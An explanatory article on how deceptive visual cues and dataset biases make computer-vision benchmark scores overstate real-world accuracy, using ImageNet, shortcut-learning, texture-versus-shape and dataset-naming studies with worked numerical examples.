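# Deceptive visual cues and the gap between benchmark scores and real-world perception in computer vision

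## What a vision benchmark measures

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from pictures, such as which animal a photograph shows, whether two photographs show the same face, or whether a scan contains a tumour. Researchers compare vision systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of pictures with correct answers and a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of pictures that a system gets right. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US military, needed to know whether the projects it paid for were making progress.

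A hospital or police force uses a benchmark score to judge how well a system will work on its own pictures. The score can be misleading. The system may rely on a deceptive cue, a feature that predicts the right answer in the benchmark but is not what the task is about, whether or not anyone planted it. The benchmark's pictures may be easier than the organization's own. Or whoever reported the result may have picked the setting that makes the system look best.

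### From pixels to a decision

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. Each point, or pixel, of a greyscale picture has a value from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026), and each pixel of a colour picture has three such values, for red, green and blue. A common procedure, which *Growing to See* (2026) follows, resizes the picture so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops it to the central 224 by 224 pixels, leaving 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers for a colour picture. The crop can remove part of the subject, such as a cow standing at the edge of the frame.

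A neural network then turns these values into a much shorter list of numbers, called features, through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Nobody designs the features. During training, the network computes an answer for a picture whose label is known, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the right answer's score. After many such shifts, the features are whatever helped to separate the labels. Some may respond to horns and hide, others to grass, and nothing in the training procedure favors the horns.

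In the last step, the network computes a score for each possible answer, usually by multiplying every feature by a weight for that answer and adding up the results. Suppose the scores are 4 for "cow", 2 for "horse" and 1 for "sheep". A standard formula called the softmax raises the constant e to each score, which gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and then divides each result by their total, which gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The system is not necessarily right in 84% of the cases where it computes 0.84, even though these numbers look like probabilities. If the task is to pick one label, the system picks the one with the highest score.

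Some newer systems have no fixed list of answers. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures with their captions, computes one list of numbers for the picture and one for each written label, then chooses the label whose list is most similar to the picture's (*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, 2026). A vision-language model takes pictures and text together and answers in text, so its testers also need a rule for matching the answer to a label.

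Many practical tasks call for a yes or a no, and then somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the answer counts as yes. Imagine a roadside camera that should raise an alarm when a cow is on the road. It takes 100 pictures, 20 with a cow and 80 without, and its owner sets the threshold at 0.5. Every picture falls into one of four cells:

| | Score above threshold: alarm | Score below threshold: no alarm |
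|---|---|---|
| Cow in the picture (20) | 18 true positives | 2 false negatives |
| No cow in the picture (80) | 4 false positives | 76 true negatives |

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Accuracy is the share of all pictures that it classifies correctly, here 18 + 76 = 94 of 100, or 94%. A camera that never raised an alarm would be 80% accurate on the same pictures, so the owner learns rather little from accuracy alone. All three figures can change when she moves the threshold.

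### What a random split guarantees

A large network can memorise its training pictures, so its accuracy on them is no evidence that it will do well on others. Researchers therefore divide their pictures, usually at random, into a training set, which the system learns from, and a test set, which they use only for scoring.

Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled pictures, of which 1,000 show cows, and 950 of those cows stand on grass. The team shuffles the pictures, trains a system on 8,000 and tests it on the other 2,000. About 200 of the test pictures will show cows, and about 190 of those cows will stand on grass. Shuffling preserves the link between cows and grass in about the same proportion in both sets, along with every other regularity in the collection, including those that nobody has noticed. Statisticians call two such sets independent and identically distributed. Geirhos, Jacobsen and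 colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a test on such pictures cannot distinguish a system that recognises the object from one that uses a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a deceptive cue.

What the team gets in return is a real guarantee. The error on the test set is an average over the pictures in it, and this average estimates the expected error, the one the team would find if it could test on endlessly many pictures from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together suffice:

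- the test pictures played no part in building the system;
- they are independent draws from one and the same population;
- there are enough of them.

The precision of a measured accuracy depends on the number of test pictures. For an accuracy p on n pictures, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If a model scores 90% on 2,000 pictures, the standard error is 0.67 percentage points, so the model's expected accuracy is very probably within about 1.3 points of the measured one.

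Independence is the condition that people break most often. *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, an online textbook from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, treats the test error as reliable only if the test pictures play no part in training or tuning the system. A team that tries several settings and keeps the one with the best test result has therefore used the test pictures to build its system. *Growing to See* does this on a small scale by reporting, for one of its methods, the best of four settings on the pictures used for scoring. Choosing among four settings can hardly raise the score much when there are 50,000 pictures. Scores might rise more when thousands of teams make such choices on the same pictures for over a decade, although evidence from newly collected pictures suggests that this reuse did less harm than theory allows for.

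The guarantee also applies only to pictures from the same population as the test pictures. It does not cover accuracy after distribution shift, which is a difference between the kinds of pictures a system was trained and tested on and those it is used on later. Two million test pictures from the same source would shrink the margin in the example from 1.3 points to 0.04, but the team would know no more about how the system performs on cows on a beach. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, traces many failed deployments to developers who never considered where their data came from or what they would do with the system's output.

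### ImageNet and the claims of human-level accuracy

The best-known vision benchmark is ImageNet. The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) warns that the name refers to both a database, which held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories by August 2014, and the much smaller benchmark that its makers drew from it for a yearly competition. The benchmark has 1,000 classes, including "abacus", "water bottle" and 120 breeds of dog. The version used since 2012 has 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures. To build the benchmark, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues queried Flickr and other search engines for each class in several languages, then paid online workers to confirm that the object was in the picture (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). They kept the test labels secret, so most researchers report accuracy on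 the validation pictures.

ImageNet's split is only partly random. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), the organisers gathered the validation and test pictures up to three years after the training pictures and shuffled only the newer ones. The paper reports that the training pictures for "canoe" show mainly canoes, while all 50 validation pictures show kayaks. Of the 50 validation pictures of planetariums, 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires. An ImageNet score therefore estimates accuracy on pictures gathered in the same way as the validation and test pictures.

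The competition ranked entries by top-5 error. A system made five guesses per picture and failed only if none matched the recorded label. The rule allowed for pictures that contained several objects but had only one label. It also gives full credit when the other four guesses are badly wrong. In an example from Freiesleben and Zezulka, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" count as correct for a picture of a miniature schnauzer.

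Progress was fast by this measure. The best error was 28.2% in 2010. In 2012 a neural network later known as AlexNet reduced it to 16.4%, while the runner-up had 26.2%, and in 2014 Google's GoogLeNet reached 6.66%. Russakovsky and colleagues gave GoogLeNet's figure a 99.9% confidence interval of 6.40% to 6.92%, which matches what the standard-error formula gives for 100,000 pictures.

Two people also labelled test pictures from the ImageNet challenge. One practised on 500 pictures, labelled 1,500 and had an error rate of 5.1%. The other practised on 100, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al.) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% and described it as the first published result to surpass humans on this challenge. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy) reported 4.82% the same month.

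"Human level" here meant the performance of one trained person, whose 5.1% error rate came from about 76 mistakes. By the standard-error formula, that figure has a margin of roughly 1.1 points either way, many times the 0.16 points by which He and colleagues beat it. Their 4.94% came from combining six networks. The best single network in their paper had a top-5 error of 5.71% on the validation images, and its first guess was wrong on 21.59% of them.

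Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of the annotator's errors to fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and 24% to not knowing that the right class was on the list. None came from failing to make out a small or thin object, which accounted for 21% of GoogLeNet's errors. Kaiming He and colleagues cautioned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 pictures, this time accepting any label that fitted. The strongest network they tabulated reached 97.8% and the best human 97.4%, a difference of four pictures. On classes of objects, as opposed to animals and plants, the human still led by 99.0% to 98.1%.

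The best systems now get about nine pictures in ten right on the first guess. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3%. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured 90.1% for the strongest network they tested, on 31,250 ImageNet validation pictures from 625 classes. When they relabelled those pictures by hand, they found that no ImageNet label was correct for 4.3% of them and more than one was correct for 37.9%, so some of the remaining errors are due to the benchmark's labels.

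The scoring rule can matter as much as the labels. LLaVA-OneVision, an openly available vision-language model, scored 43.4% on the original labels when its answer had to match one of 1,000 listed names exactly. The same model scored 62.0% on the same pictures when it could answer freely and the researchers picked the class name closest in meaning.

### From a score to a claim about use

People who cite a benchmark score as a reason to use a system seldom spell out their argument. It usually runs like this:

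1. The system's score on the test is high.
2. A high score on this test requires seeing the thing in question.
3. The test's pictures and settings match those of use.

Therefore the system will see the thing in use.

Whether a score is high can depend on the threshold someone chose. The section on thresholds gives a numerical example of this, and the section on face recognition gives practical ones. Whether a high score requires seeing is the subject of the sections on cues that predict the label, on answering questions without the pictures, on machine and human vision, and on finding and removing deceptive cues. The match between test and use comes up in the sections on why benchmark pictures are easier than the world, on face recognition, on new pictures, and on results from hospitals, wildlife cameras, police video and roads.

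The random split gives no evidence that a test score will hold in use. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide that inference into steps, from the test pictures to more pictures of the same kind, then to other benchmarks, and finally to the task itself, and each step needs its own evidence. For ImageNet, they find the step to other benchmarks weak for absolute error rates but much better supported for rankings, because a network that beats another on ImageNet tends to beat it elsewhere. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, regards rankings as the main contribution of benchmarks to science. Rankings help an engineer choose between two networks, but a hospital needs the absolute error rate to know how many tumours the system will miss.

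Even if a system relied on grass to recognize cows in the benchmark, it may still find most cows on a beach. Researchers can find out by testing it on beach pictures or by running a field test, which measures performance in the place and conditions where people will use the system.

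## Cues that predict the label without being the object

The grass in most photographs of cows is the textbook example of a deceptive cue. An exact definition needs the label Y that the system should give and a feature Z of the picture. Z is a deceptive cue if it meets two conditions:

- in the training data, knowing Z makes it easier to predict Y;
- Y does not depend on Z, so if someone changed Z and left the object alone, the right answer would stay the same.

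Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, use a definition of this form for models that control a robot from camera pictures and written instructions. Rewritten for labels, their first condition is I(Y; Z) > 0, where the mutual information I(Y; Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about Y. They tested for reliance on such a cue by training models on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then combining the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other. A model that relied on the angle attempted the wrong task. The same test for an animal classifier would need pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass.

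### Noise, attacks and honest context

Random noise, such as a speck of dust on the lens, carries no information about the animal in the picture. In a small training set, the speck might happen to fall mostly on cow pictures, and a large network can memorise that coincidence, but it will not recur in the test set and the test score will suffer. A shortcut also predicts the label in the test set, so relying on it can still produce a high score. In their 2020 paper on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when location no longer predicted the shape.

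An adversarial perturbation is a change to a picture, often too small for people to notice, that someone computes to make a model fail. A deceptive cue is in the data before anyone trains a model and requires no attacker. The two overlap, though. Geirhos and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations work at least partly by altering faint patterns that predict the labels, which makes those patterns deceptive cues too.

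Context is harder to separate from legitimate evidence. Grass does help predict cows, and a farmer who only points the camera at her own meadow loses nothing if the system uses it. If the task is to classify land cover in an aerial photograph, grass is the correct answer. The people who set the task decide which rule is intended, as Geirhos and colleagues concede. Identifying a deceptive cue therefore requires knowing what the system is for and where people will use it, as well as what is in the image.

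### Why training for accuracy selects the grass

Take a benchmark of 500 cows and 500 camels, photographed mostly where these animals live:

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows (500) | 475 | 25 |
| Camels (500) | 25 | 475 |

The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right on 950 of the 1,000 pictures (475 + 475), or 95%. If the best shape rule the network can find is right 90% of the time, whatever the background, then training that picks the more accurate rule will pick the background rule.

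With these numbers, a learner that has both rules still does best by following the background every time, as long as the shape rule's mistakes are unrelated to the background. The rules then disagree on 140 of the 1,000 pictures. The background is right on 95 of these (1,000 × 0.95 × 0.10), and the shape rule is right on the other 45 (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.90).

On 100 photographs of cows at the beach, the grass rule would score 0% and the shape rule 90%, even though the grass rule scored five points higher on the benchmark.

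A random test set preserves the link between cows and grass, so it ranks the two rules in the same order. But breaking the score down by subgroup reveals that the grass rule is wrong on all 25 cows on sand. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup of pictures where a system does worst, is therefore 0%, compared with about 90% for the shape rule.

### Why easy cues win

In the example, the cue was also the more accurate rule. Networks also learn cues because some features are much easier to learn than others. Standard training pushes up the correct answer's score, and the push is proportional to 1 minus the probability the network already gives that answer. Suppose the network starts by giving "cow" a probability of 0.5 for a picture of a cow on grass. If it learns grass early, and grass alone raises that probability to 0.95, the push from that picture drops from 0.5 to 0.05.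 The network then has only a tenth of the original push left for learning horns and hide.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, which cue a network learns depends on four parts of the learning set-up: the design of the network, the training data, the formula that measures error, and the procedure that adjusts the weights. The common error formula lets a network stop learning once it has found one simple predictor, and the common procedures favour simple functions. The design can rule out a cue. The network in the stars-and-moons experiment could use location because it had a separate weight for every position in the picture. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used location in that way.

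In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) marked pictures with a white patch of 4 × 4 pixels whose position indicated the class. Their networks were nearly perfect on test pictures with the patch and much worse on pictures without it. Reliance on the patch grew with the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. Convolutional networks relied on the patch least. Vision transformers, which cut a picture into tiles and relate every tile to every other, relied on it most when they also received the position of each tile.

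That ranking holds for a patch whose position matters and may not hold for other cues. General ability also doesn't predict which models will rely on a cue. Gerigk and colleagues built robot models on several vision-language models and trained them on the same data. The robot model built on the vision-language model with the best average benchmark score often followed the camera angle, while one built on a much smaller model never did.

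### A horse, a source tag and a watermark

Researchers often call this kind of success a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on the questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face. Geirhos and colleagues add a story about rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze, despite having only crude colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint.

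The best-known counterpart in computer vision also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of many small patches. Both recognised horses with high accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The researchers computed how much each region of a picture had contributed to the answer. The neural network relied on the horse and rider, while the older classifier often relied on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, a line of text that hardly ever appeared on other pictures. Nobody had noticed the tag in the years the benchmark had been in use.

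Highlighted regions only suggest what a classifier relies on, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by altering the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". The tag cannot account for all of that classifier's success on horse pictures, since four fifths of them lacked it. There it used other evidence, some of it legitimate (a horse with its rider) and some doubtful (the wooden hurdles of a riding course).

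The neural network also relied on a misleading cue, the padding around the pictures. It needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of oblong ones. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky next to it, and the network had learned to use the plain border as evidence for "aeroplane". Its answers changed when the padding was replaced.

ImageNet has a similar cue in its "carton" class. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many of the class's training pictures have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact there. When they laid a similar transparent watermark over every validation picture, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average fall across all the models they tested was 10.7 points. On the carton pictures, however,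 the watermark raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 40 points.

The fall of 26.7 points overstates the effect of this one cue. The average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, which suggests that most of the new mistakes were not carton predictions, perhaps because the characters covered part of the object. The rise on carton pictures is better evidence, although it comes from just 50 pictures. Larger models trained on more data depended on the watermark less, but all of them still used it to some extent. CLIP, trained on 400 million or more captioned pictures from the web, gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. The researchers found such watermarks in its training pictures of cartons too, so more data of the same kind had not removed the cue.

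The watermark did not improve benchmark scores. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one, and ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, far below its average. The shortcut therefore lowered the score on this class, but one class out of a thousand hardly affects the average. A model can rely on several such cues at once, and suppressing one can strengthen another, as discussed in the section on finding and removing deceptive cues.

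### Equal scores, different rules

The two horse classifiers were different kinds of system, and they scored well for different reasons. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) asked whether systems that are identical by design can also score well for different reasons. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere.

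They contrast this with a structural conflict, in which the cue raises the test score, so a model without it scores worse. The cows and camels above are a structural conflict because the background rule scores 95% and the shape rule 90%. If every cow stood on grass, every camel stood on sand, and the shape rule never erred, both rules would score 100%. The data would then favour neither rule, and which one the network learned could depend on accidents of training.

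To look for such accidents, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which determines random choices in training such as the starting weights. All 50 had about 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary validation pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. They then ran stress tests, which use pictures chosen to probe a particular weakness. One of these, ImageNet-C, applies artificial damage such as blur or coarse pixels to the validation pictures. At the strongest level of pixelation, the copies averaged 19.7% accuracy with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times the spread on clean pictures. Copies that did slightly better on clean pictures did not reliably do better on damaged ones, so the ordinary test score did not help in choosing among them.

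The experiment also included 30 copies of a larger model pretrained on 300 million pictures. The copies differed only in the last stage of training. They averaged 86.2% on clean pictures (standard deviation 0.1 points) and 46.2% on pictures with severely altered contrast (standard deviation 1.9 points). Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease did about equally well on pictures from camera types in the training data, but their results varied more on pictures from a new type.

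In these figures, the choice of seed explains rather little of the trouble models have in the real world. Pixelation lowered the score of every copy of ResNet-50 by more than 50 points, while the choice of seed changed the result by two or three. On ObjectNet, a benchmark of household objects in unusual places and positions, the standard deviation between copies was only 0.2 points around an average of 25.9%. However, D'Amour and colleagues note that changing the seed is a cautious test, which explores a small part of the range of models that a procedure could produce. Copies with similar averages can also make different mistakes. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures of the same classes, though some of that disagreement is to be expected from models that are mostly wrong. For a buyer, a stress test of one copy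 therefore does not quite cover the next, even if the supplier changed only the seed.

### Texture against shape

Unlike a source tag in a horse picture, fur is part of the animal, but a system that identifies cats by fur alone has not learned what most people mean by recognising cats. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested shape against texture. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted these pictures into 16 categories, including cat, elephant, clock and bottle. Each person saw each picture for 300 milliseconds.

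The measure, called shape bias, is the share of answers that name the shape, out of those that name either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1% and three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%, and the networks usually classified the cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

A second experiment in the paper tested networks that use only small patches of a picture and cannot relate distant parts to each other. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, such a network had the right class among its first five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet's validation pictures, against 92.9% for a full ResNet-50. A large part of the score is therefore available without any view of the whole object. When the textures in the training pictures were replaced with those of randomly chosen paintings, the small-patch network scored only 10.0% on pictures of that kind, while a ResNet-50 trained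 on them had a shape bias of 81%. The same network design can thus learn to rely on either texture or shape, depending on which is more useful for classifying the training pictures. Texture is useful on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where the shape-trained network was right on its first guess only 60.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the standard one.

Later work has weakened the claim that these networks recognise objects mainly by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture covers more area than the shape. They add that the people in the experiment answered by clicking icons that showed outlines. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) confirms that ResNet-50 follows the texture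 in 70–80% of cases, but reports that removing the texture from the background is enough to raise models' shape scores.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to shape bias as a measure because it ignores how often a model recognizes either cue. A model that names the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that does so in 80% and 20%. The networks they tested were close to the low end, naming the shape in 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21% when they could choose from all of ImageNet's classes. People, too, often disagreed about which texture a picture showed. Using cleaner pictures that present one cue at a time, Kim and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 used shape and texture about equally.

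Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with removal. They smoothed the texture away in one set of pictures, and in another cut each picture into a grid of 36 squares and shuffled them, which destroys contours but leaves the texture inside each square. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept:

| | Texture smoothed away | Squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 76.3% |
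| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 61.8% |
| Vision transformer | 92.1% | 63.6% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 75.8% |

A network that relied on texture should have coped with the shuffled squares. The ResNet-50 with basic training did not, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied on local shape, meaning contours and parts a few dozen pixels across. Their test shares a weakness with the one they criticise, because a shuffled picture is also unlike anything in the training set. They concede that some modern training methods alter pictures in similar ways, which may have prepared the newer models for the test. Even so, results for the same ResNet-50 differ greatly between basic and modern training, while a modern ResNet-50 differs little from a vision transformer, so training seems to matter more here than the type of network.

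Newer models generally lean further towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports this for generative models, which learn to produce pictures as well as label them, on the original conflict pictures. On the pictures of Kim and colleagues, three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and three of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, all preferred shape. The original conflict test had shown a clear preference in only one of the three OpenCLIP models. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that vision-language models also seem to use shape by default, and that rewording the prompt can shift their answers towards texture.

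The change is not universal. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that, on small images, standard networks still relied mainly on texture, while networks trained with the help of text shifted towards shape.

The part of the 2018 finding that still holds is that a network can score high on ImageNet without recognizing objects as wholes, and that older networks often failed to do so. Whether texture is misleading depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing away texture reduced networks' accuracy much more on aerial photographs than on ordinary ones. Fields and housing estates differ mainly in their surface patterns, so it makes sense for networks to rely on texture to tell them apart.

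### Turning a cue up and down

In ImageNet nobody controls how closely a cue follows the label. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, made that link adjustable. They took CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and laid a faint texture over each picture, with one texture per class. Cue precision is the probability p that the texture matches the picture's true class. For K equally common classes the texture then carries

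I = log₂K + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

bits of information about the label. With ten classes this is zero at p = 0.10, where the texture matches only by chance, and 3.3 bits at p = 1. For the cows and camels, K is 2 and p is 0.95, so the background supplies 0.71 of the one bit needed to tell them apart.

In the first version of the experiment the researchers took seven ready-made ways of turning a picture into features, most of them large pretrained networks, and trained only the last step, from features to label. They scored each result on pictures with the same link between texture and class as in training, and on conflict pictures, where the texture always belonged to the wrong class. The averages were:

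| Texture matches the class in | Accuracy, same link as in training | Accuracy, conflict pictures | Conflict answers that follow the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of pictures | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

The second column corresponds to an ordinary benchmark, and it ranks the four conditions in the reverse order of the third. As the cue became more reliable, the score rose and recognition of the object got worse. Blurring or otherwise degrading the training pictures did not help as long as the texture still predicted the class. Accuracy on conflict pictures in that condition was 5.6%.

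To test their suspicion that early training matters most, the researchers also trained whole networks from scratch, first with one level of cue precision and then with a texture that gave away the class. Before the second stage, networks that had started with an uninformative texture got 30.5% of the conflict pictures right, and those that had started at p = 0.75 got 8.8%. The better start gave no lasting protection, because that group fell to 4.7% after a single pass through the second-stage pictures, and after 48 passes every network followed the texture every time. This matters in practice because many organizations adapt a carefully pretrained model to a small collection of their own, which may contain a strong cue.

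These networks are small and far from good at the task even under the best conditions, and the cue is an artificial overlay that is more uniform than grass. The exact percentages will not carry over to other data, but the direction of the effect probably will, since it held at four strengths of the overlay, on both handwritten digits and photographs, and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

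### People use context too

People also associate cows with meadows. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but add that people's answers worsen much less than networks' answers when those surroundings are missing.

The example of the cows and camels shows how both can be true. If the shape rule were as good as a person's eyesight, and so right 99.9% of the time instead of 90%, then out of 1,000 pictures the background alone would mislead on about 50 and the shape alone on about one. When the two disagreed, the best policy would be to trust the shape, even though the link between cows and grass would be as strong as before. If fog reduced the shape rule's accuracy to 70%, the best policy would be to trust the background again, as a sensible person would. Using context is not a fault in itself. The harm comes from weak evidence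 about the object, which leaves the context to settle cases that it should only inform.

Some networks go beyond relying heavily on context and detect an absent object from the background alone. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. People hardly ever make this mistake in good light.

A shortcut does no harm as long as the correlation it relies on holds. If 95% of cows stand on grass in both the benchmark and the pictures a system is used on, a classifier that identifies cows by the grass will be right 95% of the time on both. A classifier that uses shape but is right less often would be a worse choice. Neural networks that relied on markers in hospital X-rays, and wildlife classifiers used at new camera sites, struggled because the surroundings changed between testing and use. How often this happens depends on how benchmark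 pictures differ from those people take for other purposes.

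## Why benchmark pictures are easier than the world

Most vision datasets consist of photographs that people took for other purposes. A picture passes through several rounds of selection between the camera and the benchmark, and most of them favour pictures in which the object is easy to recognise.

Photographers make the first selection of what a benchmark contains. Flickr, a common source, holds pictures that people want to share, and Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, point out that such pictures are less likely to show unusual backgrounds, odd angles, poor light or half-hidden objects. The result is capture bias, the over-representation of certain lighting, camera settings, viewpoints and framing. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) attributes it to both the camera and the photographer's tastes. Material filmed specifically for testing can have the same bias, as happened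 with police footage shot on sunny days.

Search engines return typical examples. Torralba and Efros (2011) report in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that almost every mug in a Google image search had its handle on the right. They also describe the best-known capture bias, the object's nearly constant position in the centre of the picture.

Annotators then check the pictures and tend to drop those they cannot make out. Their strictness can change scores noticeably, as researchers found when they rebuilt ImageNet's test set. For the largest recent collections, software does much of the sorting. The makers of DataComp, a collection of about a billion web pictures, kept those that resembled ImageNet's. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) found fewer distinct objects per picture in DataComp than in the two other collections it examined, and suggests this filter as a possible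 reason.

To see the combined effect of these steps, suppose people see cows on 100,000 occasions. The cow is easy to recognise in 40,000 of them (daylight, whole animal, side view) and hard in the other 60,000. A system recognises 95% of the easy cows and 50% of the hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | System's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sightings | 40,000 | 60,000 | 68% |
| Somebody takes and uploads a picture | 4,000 | 1,500 | 83% |
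| The search engine returns it | 2,000 | 300 | 89% |
| Annotators keep it | 2,000 | 200 | 91% |

The system scores 23 points higher with no change to it and no deceptive cues, and a random split would not reveal the problem.

### Naming the dataset

Measuring how far a dataset departs from the visual world would require a fair sample of that world, but any such sample would be another dataset with its own biases. Torralba and Efros therefore compared datasets with each other. They took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 well-known datasets and trained a simple classifier to identify which dataset a picture came from. It was right on 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for random guessing.

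Some of that success is harmless, because one dataset was meant to cover city streets and another the countryside. But when Torralba and Efros cut out only the cars from five datasets, a classifier still identified the right source for 61% of them, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

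They also trained classifiers to find pictures with cars, each on a single dataset, and tested each classifier on all six datasets in this part of the study. The scores are average precision, which is 100 when a system ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one.

| Trained on | Tested on the same dataset | Average on the five others |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
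| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |

The PASCAL classifier did better than the Caltech-101 one on unfamiliar pictures, but someone who saw only the middle column would pick the Caltech-101 one. Both numbers in each row also depend on how hard the test pictures are. When the task was to find people, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the other datasets, because it scored 76.7 on Caltech-101 and 61.0 on MSRC. A change in score between datasets therefore reflects both how unfamiliar the new pictures are and how difficult they are.

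These were small datasets and weak classifiers by later standards. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming game with collections built to be large and varied. They trained a network on a million pictures from each of three collections: YFCC (from Flickr), CC (from across the web) and DataComp. The network correctly classified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, against 33.3% for guessing. Across all 20 combinations of three collections out of six, accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. Even a network with 7,000 weights reached 72.4% on the original three.

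Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning tried the same task. They could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked and averaged 45.4%. The 14 who had worked in computer vision did no better than the rest.

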